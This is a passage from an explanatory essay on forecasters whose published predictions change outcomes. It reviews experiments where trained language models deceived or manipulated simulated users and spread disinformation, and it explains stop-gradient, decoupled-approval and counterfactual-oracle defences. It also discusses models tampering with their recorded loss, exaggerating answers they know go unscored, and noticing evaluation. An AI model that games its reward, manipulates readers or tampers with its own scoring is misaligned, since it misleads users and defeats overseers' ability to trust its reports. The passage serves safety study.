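A forecaster could target its readers in a similar way with little effect on its average accuracy. Suppose 2% of crowdfunding campaigns have backers who respond to forecasts as in our example, and the other 98% have a fixed 60% chance of success. A model that could tell the two groups apart would score best by forecasting 80% for the responsive group and 60% for the rest. Its forecasts for the responsive group would be 12 points too high, but its average forecast would be only 0.24 points too high.

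Williams and colleagues found the harmful behavior hard to remove. Adding safety data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations often helped, but in a ticket-booking task it changed the form of the deception. The model trained without filtering learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, while the model trained with filtering learned to talk users out of booking.

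Conversations in these experiments lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to 10 turns was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm. Williams and colleagues attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation over long conversations more effective.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these environments for GRPO in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the reward for each response was a simulated user's predicted satisfaction. The simulated user judged each response separately, so the reward for influence did not cancel out the way it does when sampled forecasts share one outcome.

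The researchers trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using equal numbers of exploitable and other users. They measured how much more each model engaged in the harmful behavior with exploitable users than with the others. In the therapy environment, larger models exploited these users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In the advice and political environments, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72.

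In further tests, the researchers traced this reversal to differences between the environments. In the therapy environment, the prompt described the model as a therapist and stated which users were vulnerable. In the advice environment, the model had to infer from a user's writing style that the user wanted validation, and larger models were better at this. When the researchers made the advice environment resemble the therapy one in these respects, the correlation with model size moved toward the one seen in the therapy environment.

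Safety training also affected how much models exploited users. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training exploited users in the therapy environment about as much as the smallest chat models did. Safety training can prevent exploitation by making harmful responses too rare for GRPO to reinforce. But a 4-billion-parameter model that began with no measured exploitation later exploited users more than the two smaller models in its family.

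### Persuading audiences and shoppers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The model then trained on the message the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages. The reward depended on the audience's choice and included no check on accuracy.

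The table shows results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, measured in percentage points above 50%.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Behavior measured | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
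| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The rate of harmful behavior rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models, both training methods and five kinds of harmful behavior. The link between success and deception is less consistent. In the sales task, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by about 40% although its win rate barely changed. Llama became more persuasive on social media while spreading less disinformation. The models had evidently also found other ways to influence their audience.

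Some of this influence carried over to real people. In 520 of 925 comparisons of sales messages (56%), participants said the trained Llama model's message would make them more likely to buy the product. The test did not measure actual purchases.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied influence on people's predictions. In its main experiment, a chatbot advises a simulated shopper who cannot see the products' features. An immediate rating of the advice depends on how well the shopper expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation with false claims. Training on immediate ratings increased satisfaction but made the purchases worse. One trained model falsely told a shopper that two televisions had the required 8K resolution.

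The researchers then let the simulated shopper see the result of the purchase before giving a rating. Training on these later ratings improved both satisfaction and the purchases. A study with 200 people compared a chatbot trained on immediate ratings with one trained on later ratings. On a scale where −1 means a purchase that fails the buyer's requirement and 1 means the cheapest suitable product, the first chatbot averaged −0.16 and the second 0.43. Their regret rates were 64% and 23%, but their immediate ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5.

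Waiting for the outcome helps in this case because false expectations no longer raise the reward. It could make things worse for a forecaster trained for accuracy, because the forecast's influence on the outcome can then affect its score.

Most of this training used language models to simulate users. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with real people and found that the simulated users were more sycophantic and more alike, and that their feedback developed differently over several turns. A uniform audience is probably easier to exploit, because a single strategy can work on everyone. The training experiments may therefore overstate how easily a model would learn to influence the public.

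### The missing experiment

No published experiment has trained a capable language model for accuracy on live questions that its forecasts could affect. The closest experiments each meet only some of these conditions. Krueger et al. and Hudson rewarded accuracy, but used small models in artificial environments. The experiments on language models influencing users rewarded approval or persuasion rather than accuracy. FutureWorld trained a language model on live questions, but nothing indicates that anyone outside the project read its forecasts before the questions resolved.

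Other recent forecasting systems rule out influence by design. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and a Brier reward on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions that had already been resolved. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* uses 680 questions that resolved only after reinforcement learning had ended, so their outcomes could not affect the reward.

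A direct test would show each sampled forecast to a separate group of readers, wait for that group's outcome, and train on the score. It would also need a control model whose forecasts nobody reads. Both models might become overconfident for reasons unrelated to influence, as some models trained with GRPO on historical questions have, so only a difference between them would suggest that training had rewarded influence.

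Comparing forecasters trained with different scoring rules would be a further check. Turtel and colleagues trained forecasters with several strictly proper scores, which all share the same optimal forecast when the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. A model that exploited its influence would misstate the probability by a different amount under each score, as happens with the Brier and log scores in the crowdfunding example.

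## Does blocking the gradient through the outcome remove the incentive?

A developer who wants accurate forecasts can remove the influence term from the update on purpose. Suppose the crowdfunding website trains its model against a simulator that outputs the probability of success, f(p). Backpropagation through the simulator finds both terms of the gradient and leads to a forecast of 80%. To drop the influence term, the developer applies a stop-gradient to the simulator's output and minimizes

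L(p, stop[f(p)]),

where stop[f(p)] has the same value as f(p) but a derivative of zero. Oesterheld and colleagues call the equivalent expression for scores the stop-gradient objective. No ordinary function equals its input everywhere and also has a slope of zero, so the notation stands for an instruction to the training software. In the common machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, it takes one line of code.

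### Why training comes to rest at a fixed point

With the outcome's probability frozen, the derivative of the loss is

w(p) (p − f(p)),

where w(p) depends on the scoring rule. It is 2 for the Brier loss and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log loss. As long as w(p) is positive, the derivative is zero only where p = f(p), so training can come to rest only at a fixed point. In the crowdfunding example that is 60% under either score.

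Stop-gradient training, like gradient descent on sampled scores, differentiates the score before averaging over outcomes, so it ignores how the forecast changes their probabilities. At the performative optimum of 80%, the derivative it computes is 0.24 instead of zero, so training lowers the forecast.

Stop-gradient training can increase the expected loss. If the website's forecast starts at 80%, training with the stop-gradient lowers it to 60% and raises the expected loss from 0.232 to 0.240. A developer who monitored only the loss might conclude that something had gone wrong.

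Oesterheld and colleagues prove that training on the stop-gradient objective converges to a fixed point if it starts close enough to that point, the steps are small enough, and the forecast's influence near the point is weak enough. For a yes-or-no event, the influence is weak enough if the slope of f at the fixed point is between −1 and 1. Small steps also help when influence is strongly self-defeating. For example, when f(p) = 1 − p, full retraining from 20% alternates between 20% and 80% forever. If each update instead moves the forecast by a tenth of the Brier score's derivative, the forecast goes from 20% to 32%, 39% and 44%, and approaches 50%.

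Treutlein and Hudson extend the result to Stuart Armstrong's proposed backwards-facing oracle, in which each update lowers the average loss over all past outcomes. They show that if the oracle's forecasts converge, the limit is a fixed point.

### The oracle game

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe the stop-gradient objective as a game between two players. The first player chooses the forecast p to match the second player's number, q. The second player chooses q to match f(p), the true probability after the forecast. In a Nash equilibrium, p = q and q = f(p), so the equilibria of this "oracle game" are exactly the fixed points of f.

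Suppose the players start at the performative optimum, with p at 80% and q at 68%. The first player does better by moving p to 68%. The second player then moves q to f(0.68) = 63.2%, and the first player follows. Both p and q approach 60% as the players keep alternating. This process is repeated retraining, and if the first player takes only a small step each time, it becomes gradient descent on the stop-gradient objective. If the first player were instead the leader in a Stackelberg game, it would choose 80%.

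The two players could be parts of a single system. Treutlein and Hudson imagine an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, with one module that issues forecasts and another that updates the system's beliefs. The forecasting module tries to match those beliefs, which reflect the forecast's effects.

Oesterheld and colleagues connect the oracle game to a dispute in decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it, whether or not the action is the cause. If a forecaster follows causal decision theory and believes that the outcome's probability is correlated with its forecast but not caused by it, it treats that probability as given. Its only ratifiable choices, meaning those that still look best once it has decided on them, are the game's equilibria.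 An evidential forecaster would take the correlation into account and choose the performative optimum.

The comparison depends on that belief about causes. When backers read a forecast and respond to it, the forecast does cause the outcome, so a causal forecaster with accurate beliefs would also choose 80%. The two theories disagree only if the link between forecast and outcome is not causal, for example if backers never see the forecast but predict it by running a copy of the model. A developer therefore can't get the effect of a stop-gradient just by building a system that follows causal decision theory.

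### Two accurate forecasts for one bank

The crowdfunding example has only one fixed point, so training that reaches a fixed point has no choice to make. The bank-run example has three, at 10%, 60% and 90%. There, the stop-gradient derivative under the Brier loss is

2(p − f(p)) = 3(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Training therefore ends at a forecast of 10% if it starts below 60% and 90% if it starts above 60%, and both forecasts are accurate. Gradient descent on sampled scores ends at the same forecasts.

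A search over all forecasts would instead choose 100%, after which a run happens with probability 0.946. Gradient descent on both terms can end at 100% or near 3%. The table compares the methods, and its last column shows the chance of a run averaged over starting forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

| Method | Final forecast | Chance of a run after it | Average chance of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
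| Retraining or stop-gradient | 10% or 90% | 10% or 90% | 42% |
| Gradient descent on both terms, in small steps | 3% or 100% | 8% or 95% | 50% |
| Search over all forecasts | 100% | 95% | 95% |

The stop-gradient removes any reward for moving the bank toward a more predictable outcome, but the bank still fails in 42% of cases on average. For most starting forecasts, gradient descent ends on the same side with or without the stop-gradient, and the starting forecast affects the bank far more than the stop-gradient does. Only a search that can compare distant forecasts ends in a bank run reliably.

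In practice, a model trained on historical records would probably start with a low forecast, because most banks never suffer a run. Stop-gradient training would then keep the forecast near 10%. The same training could do harm if the model started during a panic with a first forecast of 70%.

Chance can also determine which fixed point the forecast approaches, because a real update uses a single outcome instead of the average. If each update again moves the forecast by a tenth of the derivative, a forecast of 55% rises to 64% when a run happens, and the average update then pushes it toward 90%. When no run happens, the forecast falls to 44%, and the average update then pushes it toward 10%. Smaller steps make such jumps less likely but slow training.

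A guarantee of accuracy also doesn't determine which forecast a learner chooses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove, under some continuity and boundedness conditions, that a learner has no regret exactly when its average inaccuracy tends to zero. They define regret with the outcomes held fixed, so a learner that kept switching between 10% and 90% would have no regret if each forecast was accurate when made.

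Some proposals don't leave the choice among fixed points to training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes having separate, audited code make the choice. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes answering with a set of values that treats all the self-fulfilling ones even-handedly. But a published set would also affect readers, who might respond differently to "10% or 90%" than to either number alone.

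### Where there is a gradient to block

Blocking the gradient through the outcome works only where the training software could otherwise compute a gradient from the outcome back to the forecast, as it can with a differentiable simulator. It could also do so with the simulated users in Hudson's steering experiments, where removing the gradient through the user's choice reduced steering that the models had already learned.

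With a real campaign there is no such path, and gradient descent on the score already ignores the influence, so a stop-gradient changes nothing.

Blocking the gradient through the outcome also changes nothing under a policy gradient, but there the forecast's influence on the outcome still affects the update through the rewards. To remove that influence, the developer has to separate the forecast that earns the reward from the forecast that affected the outcome.

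### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) presents a way to break this link for a related problem, in which an agent can tamper with its own feedback. For example, the agent might press a button that adds points to every rating it receives. An ordinary policy gradient reinforces pressing the button because high ratings follow.

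In decoupled approval, the agent draws two independent samples from its policy at each step. It carries out the first, called the action, and only proposes the second, called the query. A supervisor rates the query, and training makes the query more or less likely according to that rating. If the agent's action is to press the button, the next rating is inflated, but that rating applies to a query sampled independently of the action, so pressing the button gains nothing on average.

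The proof is short. The rating that the agent receives for a query k is δ(k) + c, where δ(k) is the supervisor's true approval and c is the amount that tampering adds. The expected update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k)],

where π(k) is the probability that the policy samples k. The last term splits into a product because the agent chose its action independently of the query. Its second factor is zero, since probabilities always sum to 1 and their changes cancel out. What remains is the update that the agent would have received without tampering.

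The argument assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every query. Some assumption is unavoidable, because no algorithm could learn from the ratings if the agent could replace them all with a constant. Uesato and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated 3D environment designed for studying tampering. Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning tampered, while the decoupled agents did not and still performed their task well.

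Oesterheld and colleagues point out that decoupling could implement the stop-gradient objective when a developer can't differentiate the score. This is the case when a language model writes its forecast as text. The website would sample two forecasts, publish the first, and use the outcome to score and reinforce only the second.

Suppose the model forecasts 60% half the time and 80% half the time. Publishing 60% leads to a success rate of 60%, and publishing 80% leads to 68%, so the average is 64% whichever forecast the website scores.

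| | Expected loss of 60% | Expected loss of 80% | Forecast that training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website scores the published forecast | 0.240 | 0.232 | 80% |
| Website scores an independent forecast | 0.232 | 0.256 | 60% |

The proof by Uesato and colleagues does not cover this use, because influencing the outcome does not add a fixed amount to a forecast's score. A success instead of a failure lowers the Brier loss of an 80% forecast by 0.6 but that of a 60% forecast by only 0.2. So although decoupling removes the influence term, it does not recover the scores that forecasts would have earned if the website had published nothing. Training then fits the forecasts to a world that the published ones have already changed. The result is a fixed point that depends on the starting forecast, as in the bank example.

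With decoupling, the developer doesn't need to know f or recognize influence when it occurs. Uesato and colleagues make the same point about tampering, which a supervisor may be unable to detect. But the two samples must be independent. If a language model draws two forecasts from one chain of reasoning, an update that reinforces the reasoning can still reward its effect on readers. The website would need to sample two complete responses and reinforce only the one that nobody read.

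Group-based methods such as GRPO already sample several responses to each question. If the website publishes an extra response that is not in the scored group, this removes the whole influence term, including the small share that a learned baseline would leave. This requires sampling one more response per question.

Uesato and colleagues' decoupled version of Q-learning needs an extra correction because the agent proposes some queries more often than others. They found that without this correction, the algorithm can converge to tampering.

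### Diluting the influence instead

Prediction markets weaken the influence term without changing the update. In a model by Treutlein and Hudson, the market's forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts, and each trader receives a proper score for their own forecast. A trader with a small weight has little effect on the outcome, so they do best by forecasting accurately.

If the traders in the crowdfunding example are equal, each trader's derivative contains the whole accuracy term and a fraction w of the influence term, where w is the trader's weight. In equilibrium, they all forecast (0.72 − 0.4w)/(1.2 − 0.8w). A single trader would forecast 80%, two would each forecast 65%, and ten would each forecast 61%.

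This protection disappears if one trader dominates. Treutlein and Hudson note that the small traders would still forecast the outcome accurately, but the market's overall forecast could be wrong. The protection also requires the traders to act separately. Ten copies of one model that learn from their combined score would have the same incentive as a single trader.

### Selecting models by their scores

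A stop-gradient affects only the update that contains it. A developer might train one forecaster with a stop-gradient and another on both gradient terms, then keep the one with the lower live loss. Given enough outcomes, the developer will keep the second, whose loss is 0.232 compared with 0.240 for the first. Selection in an outer loop can therefore restore the incentive, as it did for small learners in experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

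Selection can also affect events when every candidate is accurate. In the bank example, forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected loss only because they are equally far from 50%. If the upper fixed point were at 95% instead, its expected Brier loss would be 0.0475, compared with 0.09 at 10%. A developer who trained 20 models from different starting forecasts, all with a stop-gradient, and kept the one with the best live score would choose a model that forecasts 95%. The bank would then have a 95% chance of failing, as forecast.

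Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this preference. Under any strictly proper score, a fixed point that lies between two others never has the best score of the three, so selection by score favors the most extreme fixed points.

A developer can avoid this by comparing candidates only on questions that had already resolved, which forecasts cannot influence. But developers do not control all the selection their models undergo. Hudson lists economic competition as another source. If customers choose between forecasting companies by their published track records, they favor companies whose forecasts make events more predictable, however those companies train their models.

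### Searching for a fixed point inside the model

The stop-gradient also doesn't limit what a model computes before it answers, so the model might check a draft forecast against its expected effects. The researcher Abram Demski explored this possibility with the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine that answers questions about anything and whose answers people act on. In the bank example, the model might draft 55%, work out that publishing this would make the probability of a run 54%, revise the draft, and continue until it reached 10%. The process that otherwise takes many rounds of retraining would happen before the first forecast was published.

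A model might not need a detailed picture of itself to produce self-fulfilling prophecies. The essay *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* argues that a Predict-O-Matic with only a rough model of itself could produce them just by believing in extremely accurate predictors.

When a model searches for a forecast, the effect of stop-gradient training depends on what it searches for. If it looks for the forecast with the best expected score, it reports that a bank run is certain. The stop-gradient derivative at that forecast is 2(1 − 0.946) = 0.108, so training pushes the forecast down, against the search. But if the model lists the accurate forecasts and then picks one, the derivative is zero whichever it picks, so training neither rewards nor discourages the rule it uses to choose. A model that always picked the fixed point at 90% could keep doing so throughout training.

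Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge the risk that oracles with a stop-gradient will optimize outcomes to find fixed points, and they consider oracles that forecast only what they cannot influence to be the safest. Among oracles that do have influence, they still prefer those with a stop-gradient, both because the forecasts are accurate and because the choice of fixed point depends on the starting point and the details of the procedure rather than on a goal. The second reason no longer holds if the model searches among the fixed points for one that serves its own goals.

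### Would training produce such a search?

*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) gives a reason to expect that ordinary training discourages manipulation. Demski uses "partial agency" to mean optimization that works through some channels of influence and ignores others. A predictor trained by gradient descent is an example, because training adjusts its predictions to match the world but does not reward it for influencing the world to make them come true.

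Suppose a network could make a later question much easier by answering an earlier one slightly worse. Training weakens whatever produced the worse answer. When the easier question arrives, training strengthens whatever answers it well, including parts of the network that did not contribute to the worse answer and so were not weakened. The part that manipulates the later question therefore becomes weaker relative to the others and eventually disappears.

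In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah traced this to an assumption built into many learning algorithms, that each data point is independent of the others. An algorithm that assumes this can't credit an answer for its effect on later data. Demski replied that the assumption isn't necessary. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that weighs all computable hypotheses by how well they predict, doesn't make it and still doesn't reward manipulation.

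For example, suppose the crowdfunding website publishes a weighted average of two hypotheses, one that always forecasts 80% and one that always forecasts 65%. While the first has nearly all the weight, 68% of campaigns succeed. The second is closer to that figure, so it gains weight, even though only the first raised the success rate. The published forecast then falls toward 65%. As with the GRPO samples that share one outcome, the forecast's influence on the success rate benefits every hypothesis equally, so none gains an advantage from it.

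Demski does not regard this as an argument against inner optimizers, trained models that themselves search for outputs that serve some goal. The competition works only if different parts of the network can benefit from manipulation without bearing its disadvantages. In an inner optimizer, the same structure may both plan the manipulation and exploit it, in which case training strengthens the whole structure. Evan Hubinger, whose work on short-sighted learners prompted the essay, added that a model that optimizes through every channel might be simpler than one that ignores some of them, and that training may favor simple models. Demski agreed that such models might appear in practice but argued that they would lose out in the long run if training penalizes manipulation.

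### What the model learned to pursue

Even an update with no influence term doesn't determine what the trained model will do in new situations. The model might learn to report its beliefs or to make its measured loss small, and on historical questions both lead to the same answers. When people start reading the forecasts, a model that learned to report its beliefs reports a fixed point, while one that learned to make its loss small reports whatever scores best. Hudson lists the latter behavior as a way for a model to exploit its influence even though no gradient ever passed through an outcome.

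Wei Dai, another commenter on Demski's essay, described a more extreme case. A model might learn the goal of lowering the number in the computer's memory that records its loss. It would answer questions well while that was the best way to lower the number. Once it was capable enough, it might exploit a software flaw to overwrite the number. Training that ignores effects on later questions would not prevent this, because the model would be manipulating its loss on the current question. Demski accepted that ignoring effects on later questions and not manipulating the current one are different properties.

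Hubinger doubted that training would produce this goal, because a model has to understand the computer it runs on before it can care about a location in memory. He expected inner optimizers to have simpler goals defined in terms of their inputs. Wei Dai answered that the simpler goals would also predict less well, so enough training on sufficiently varied data might select a model that cared about the recorded loss. Neither offered an experiment. They disagreed about which goals training finds first, and a stop-gradient does not directly affect that.

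Stop-gradient training on live questions offers some protection that historical questions cannot. Suppose a model that has learned to seek a good score forecasts an 80% chance of success for a campaign, but such campaigns succeed 68% of the time. The update then lowers the forecast. Historical questions never produce that correction, because the score-seeking model and an honest one give the same answers to them. The protection only covers inaccurate forecasts, so it doesn't correct a model for preferring one accurate forecast to another. A model that can tell which questions its trainers will score could also forecast accurately on those and exaggerate on the rest.

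## Does scoring only on outcomes the forecast could not affect remove the incentive?

A stop-gradient leaves the forecast's effect in the outcomes and drops it from one kind of update. Counterfactual scoring takes the effect out of the outcomes themselves: the developer scores a forecast only on an outcome that it could not have affected, for example because nobody read it. The best-known design of this kind is the counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed for AI systems that only answer questions. On the crowdfunding website it would work as follows:

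1. The model forecasts a campaign's chance of success, and the website stores the forecast where nobody can see it.
2. A random draw decides whether the forecast stays hidden. The model can neither predict the draw nor influence it.
3. If the forecast stays hidden, an automated system waits for the campaign to end and scores the forecast with a proper score. The score is the model's reward.
4. Otherwise the model receives a reward of zero and its episode ends. Only then does the website publish the forecast.

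The reward is therefore I × S, where S is the score and I is 1 for a hidden forecast and 0 for a published one. Published forecasts have considerable influence, but their reward is fixed at zero before anyone reads them.

### Why the influence term vanishes

Suppose that half of the campaigns succeed when nobody sees a forecast, and that the website hides a share h of its forecasts. The expected Brier loss of a forecast p is then

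h × L(p, 0.5) = h [(p − 0.5)² + 0.25].

The derivative of the loss is 2h(p − 0.5). The response function f does not appear in it, because f describes what happens after people read the forecast. The influence term is therefore zero, and the loss is lowest at 50%, whatever the value of h.

This is a property of the score, so it does not depend on how the developer trains the model. The expected loss is 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, 0.26 for 60% and 0.34 for 80%, so a policy gradient pushes the model toward 50%. Q-learning estimates the same averages. An outer loop that ranks models by their hidden scores keeps the one that forecasts 50%, and a model that searches for the best-scoring forecast before it answers also chooses 50%. A stop-gradient does not guarantee this result under a policy gradient, selection by live scores or a search inside the model.

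The guarantee holds only if the model cannot influence the draw that decides whether its forecast is published. Under the negative Brier loss, an honest forecast receives −0.25 on average when it stays hidden and 0 when the website publishes it. A model that could affect the draw would therefore gain by getting its forecasts published.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of answers that its developers consider safe. This limits what an answer can contain, but it would not help the website, because "60%" and "80%" are equally short answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend this design for questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it.

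### Supervised learning on randomly selected questions

The design is close to ordinary machine learning. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) explains that an erasure means the developer has picked this question as a training example. The developer then uses ordinary supervised training, comparing the stored forecast with a label. People may look at the question to produce the label, but the forecast must not influence the label.

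Training on historical questions also meets that condition, but a model trained on last year's campaigns may meet a new kind of campaign, or may recognize that a question is old. The random draw has an advantage here, which Wei Dai takes from Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Any live question may turn out to be a training question, and the draw takes place only after the model has answered. If the model cannot predict the draw, the questions it trains on cannot differ noticeably from the questions people use it for. New kinds of campaign enter the training data as soon as they appear on the website, although the model may forecast them badly until it has learned from enough of them.

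### An accurate answer to a different question

The trained model forecasts 50%, which is correct for campaigns whose forecasts nobody reads. But the website publishes most of its forecasts, and f(0.5) = 0.56, so 56% of the campaigns with published forecasts succeed, 6 points more than the model forecast. Stop-gradient training would have avoided this error by reaching the fixed point at 60%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured an error of this kind in a small experiment. A neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. These profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the prediction. When the prediction was published, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network trained only on hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published predictions.

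Error remains because publishing a prediction changes what the company earns. A company that would earn 10 if nobody read the prediction gets a prediction of 10 and then earns 7 + 6 = 13. Only a prediction of 17.5 would be right after publication. The mean squared error of the published predictions across the 26 companies settles at about 19. The experiment illustrates the method's loss of accuracy but not its ability to stop a network from exploiting its influence on outcomes, since this network learned by ordinary supervised training, which would not have exploited that influence anyway.

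Sometimes people want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) points out that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want its predictions to be self-negating. Suppose a student has a 40% chance of graduating without help and an 80% chance with it, and the school helps every student whose forecast is below 60%. No published forecast can be accurate, because any forecast below 60% brings help and raises the chance to 80%, while any other forecast leaves it at 40%. If the forecast is hidden, the correct answer is 40%, and publishing that number afterward gets the student help.

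Hidden-answer scoring also avoids the choice among fixed points. Suppose the bank in the earlier example has a 12% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. Training then leads to a forecast of 12% from any starting point, whereas stop-gradient training could end at 10% or 90%. Publishing the 12% forecast makes the chance of a run 10.9%.

### What the hidden answers cost

Only the developer benefits from a hidden forecast. If the website hides 1% of its forecasts, only one forecast in 100 provides a training signal. Distinguishing an accurate 50% forecast from a 60% forecast at two standard errors takes about 400 hidden outcomes, and so about 40,000 forecasts. A system that asked 500 questions a day, as FutureWorld did, would need 80 days. Hiding 10% would cut that to eight days, but one reader in ten would get no forecast.

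The developer can recover part of this loss by using each hidden question's outcome to score many sampled forecasts, including those of later models. This works because the outcome is the same for every possible forecast. The figure of 400 outcomes above is already based on scoring both forecasts on the same campaigns. Reusing outcomes this way would give misleading scores on published questions, where each forecast changes its own outcome.

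Hiding a forecast can also harm the person it is about. If a school has 10,000 students like the one above and hides 1% of its forecasts, 100 students get no help, and about 40 fewer of them graduate.

Some questions have no answer unless somebody acts, such as Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of whether a medical treatment will work. The model's forecast is useful only if doctors also test the treatment in cases where the forecast is hidden from them. If they give the treatment only after reading a favorable forecast, the hidden cases include no treated patients, and the model has no results to learn from.

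*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which people can read every real answer. Answers are erased only in the world model that the system uses for planning, where it calculates which answer would be best if nobody read it. However, the calculation is only as good as that world model, and if nobody ever hides a real answer, there are no real outcomes to check it against.

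### When hidden answers are not fully hidden

The influence term is zero only if the hidden forecast reaches nobody. Backers may notice that a campaign has no forecast and react to that, but their reaction is the same whatever the model forecast. It therefore changes the campaign's chance of success without giving the model an incentive to misstate that chance. If backers distrust campaigns without a forecast and 45% of those campaigns succeed, the model learns to forecast 45%.

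A leak of the number itself is different. Suppose a share λ of the hidden forecasts reaches the backers, who respond as they would to a published one. A training method that follows both terms of the gradient then settles at

p = (1 − 0.68λ)/(2 − 1.6λ).

If one hidden forecast in ten leaks, the result is 50.7%. If half leak, it is 55%, and if all leak, it is 80%, as before. Small leaks do little damage here partly because the success rate is 50% when the forecast goes unread, and near 50% a slight change in that rate barely affects how predictable the outcome is.

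### Other forecasts and other forecasters

Hiding one forecast does not stop backers from reading another. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

The warning applies equally to competitors. Suppose two websites forecast the same campaigns and each hides 1% of its forecasts, using its own random draw. When the first website hides a forecast, backers can still read the second website's forecast 99% of the time. If the two models are alike and both publish p, the campaigns that the first website scores succeed with probability

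0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × (0.36 + 0.4p).

Setting this equal to p gives 59.8%. Both websites have followed the procedure correctly and ended up almost exactly at the fixed point that retraining reaches. A commenter on Wei Dai's post predicted that unless the developers share one random draw, their oracles will learn from one another's published answers. With a shared draw, both websites would forecast 50%.

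In this example, neither website gains from exaggerating, because its own forecast doesn't affect the outcomes on which it is scored. The incentive returns if one company runs both websites on the same model and selects among candidate models by their hidden scores. A model's published forecasts on one website then make its hidden forecasts on the other easier to get right, so selection favors models whose published forecasts influence outcomes.

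Different questions can interact in the same way. If backers have limited money, a published forecast for one campaign affects a rival campaign whose forecast is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a developer to ask several questions under a single erasure, which hides either all the answers or none of them. A website with thousands of competing campaigns would then have to hide every forecast on some days.

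Earlier published forecasts can also affect the outcomes used for scoring. Suppose, as in the section on slow influence, that the success rate keeps half of its old value each week. A campaign whose forecast is hidden this week then starts with a success rate that past published forecasts have raised, and training leads to about 54% instead of 50%. An outer loop that compared whole websites after months of operation would favor 55%, because each website's published forecasts affect the success rates on which its later hidden forecasts are scored.

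In the comments on Wei Dai's post, Ofer described a learning algorithm that could exploit such a link between episodes. It resets a model's parameters to random values after every failed episode and leaves them unchanged after a success. Each update depends only on the current episode, but over a long run the algorithm keeps the models whose behavior makes future episodes succeed. According to another commenter, most commonly used algorithms do optimize each episode's reward separately, but there is no mechanical test for whether a given algorithm does.

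### What the model does when people read its answers

Training never scores a published forecast, so the case for trusting one depends on the model treating hidden and published questions alike. The choice of which forecasts to hide comes after the model has made them, so if that choice is truly random, the model cannot tell the two kinds of question apart. But if the website hid forecasts mainly for small campaigns, to annoy fewer customers, a model could learn that its answers about large campaigns are never scored. Nothing in training would then control those answers, and exaggerating them would bring neither reward nor penalty.

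This is a practical concern because current models often notice when they are being evaluated. In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that AI systems are likely to know when someone is testing them, and that a model that seems honest may only be pretending.

Even a perfectly random draw does not determine what the model has learned to pursue. In response to Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that the loss comes from a physical system, which the oracle's output could in principle affect. Making that system hard to hack is a familiar containment problem. Wei Dai replied that storing the output in memory and comparing it with an independent label by simple arithmetic should leave far less room for tampering than letting people react to the output first.

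As with a stop-gradient, training might still produce a model that would tamper with its recorded loss if it could. Wei Dai added that even a model that only tries to bring its forecast close to the label is not entirely safe, because it could also move the label. The developer wants a model that minimizes its loss as though it could not influence the label, even when it can. Wei Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and doubted that training would reliably produce one.

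The post also names dangers that hiding does not prevent. For example, a model might predict that a hostile group will one day control the labels, and then give the answers that group would mark as correct.

### Calculating the unaffected outcome

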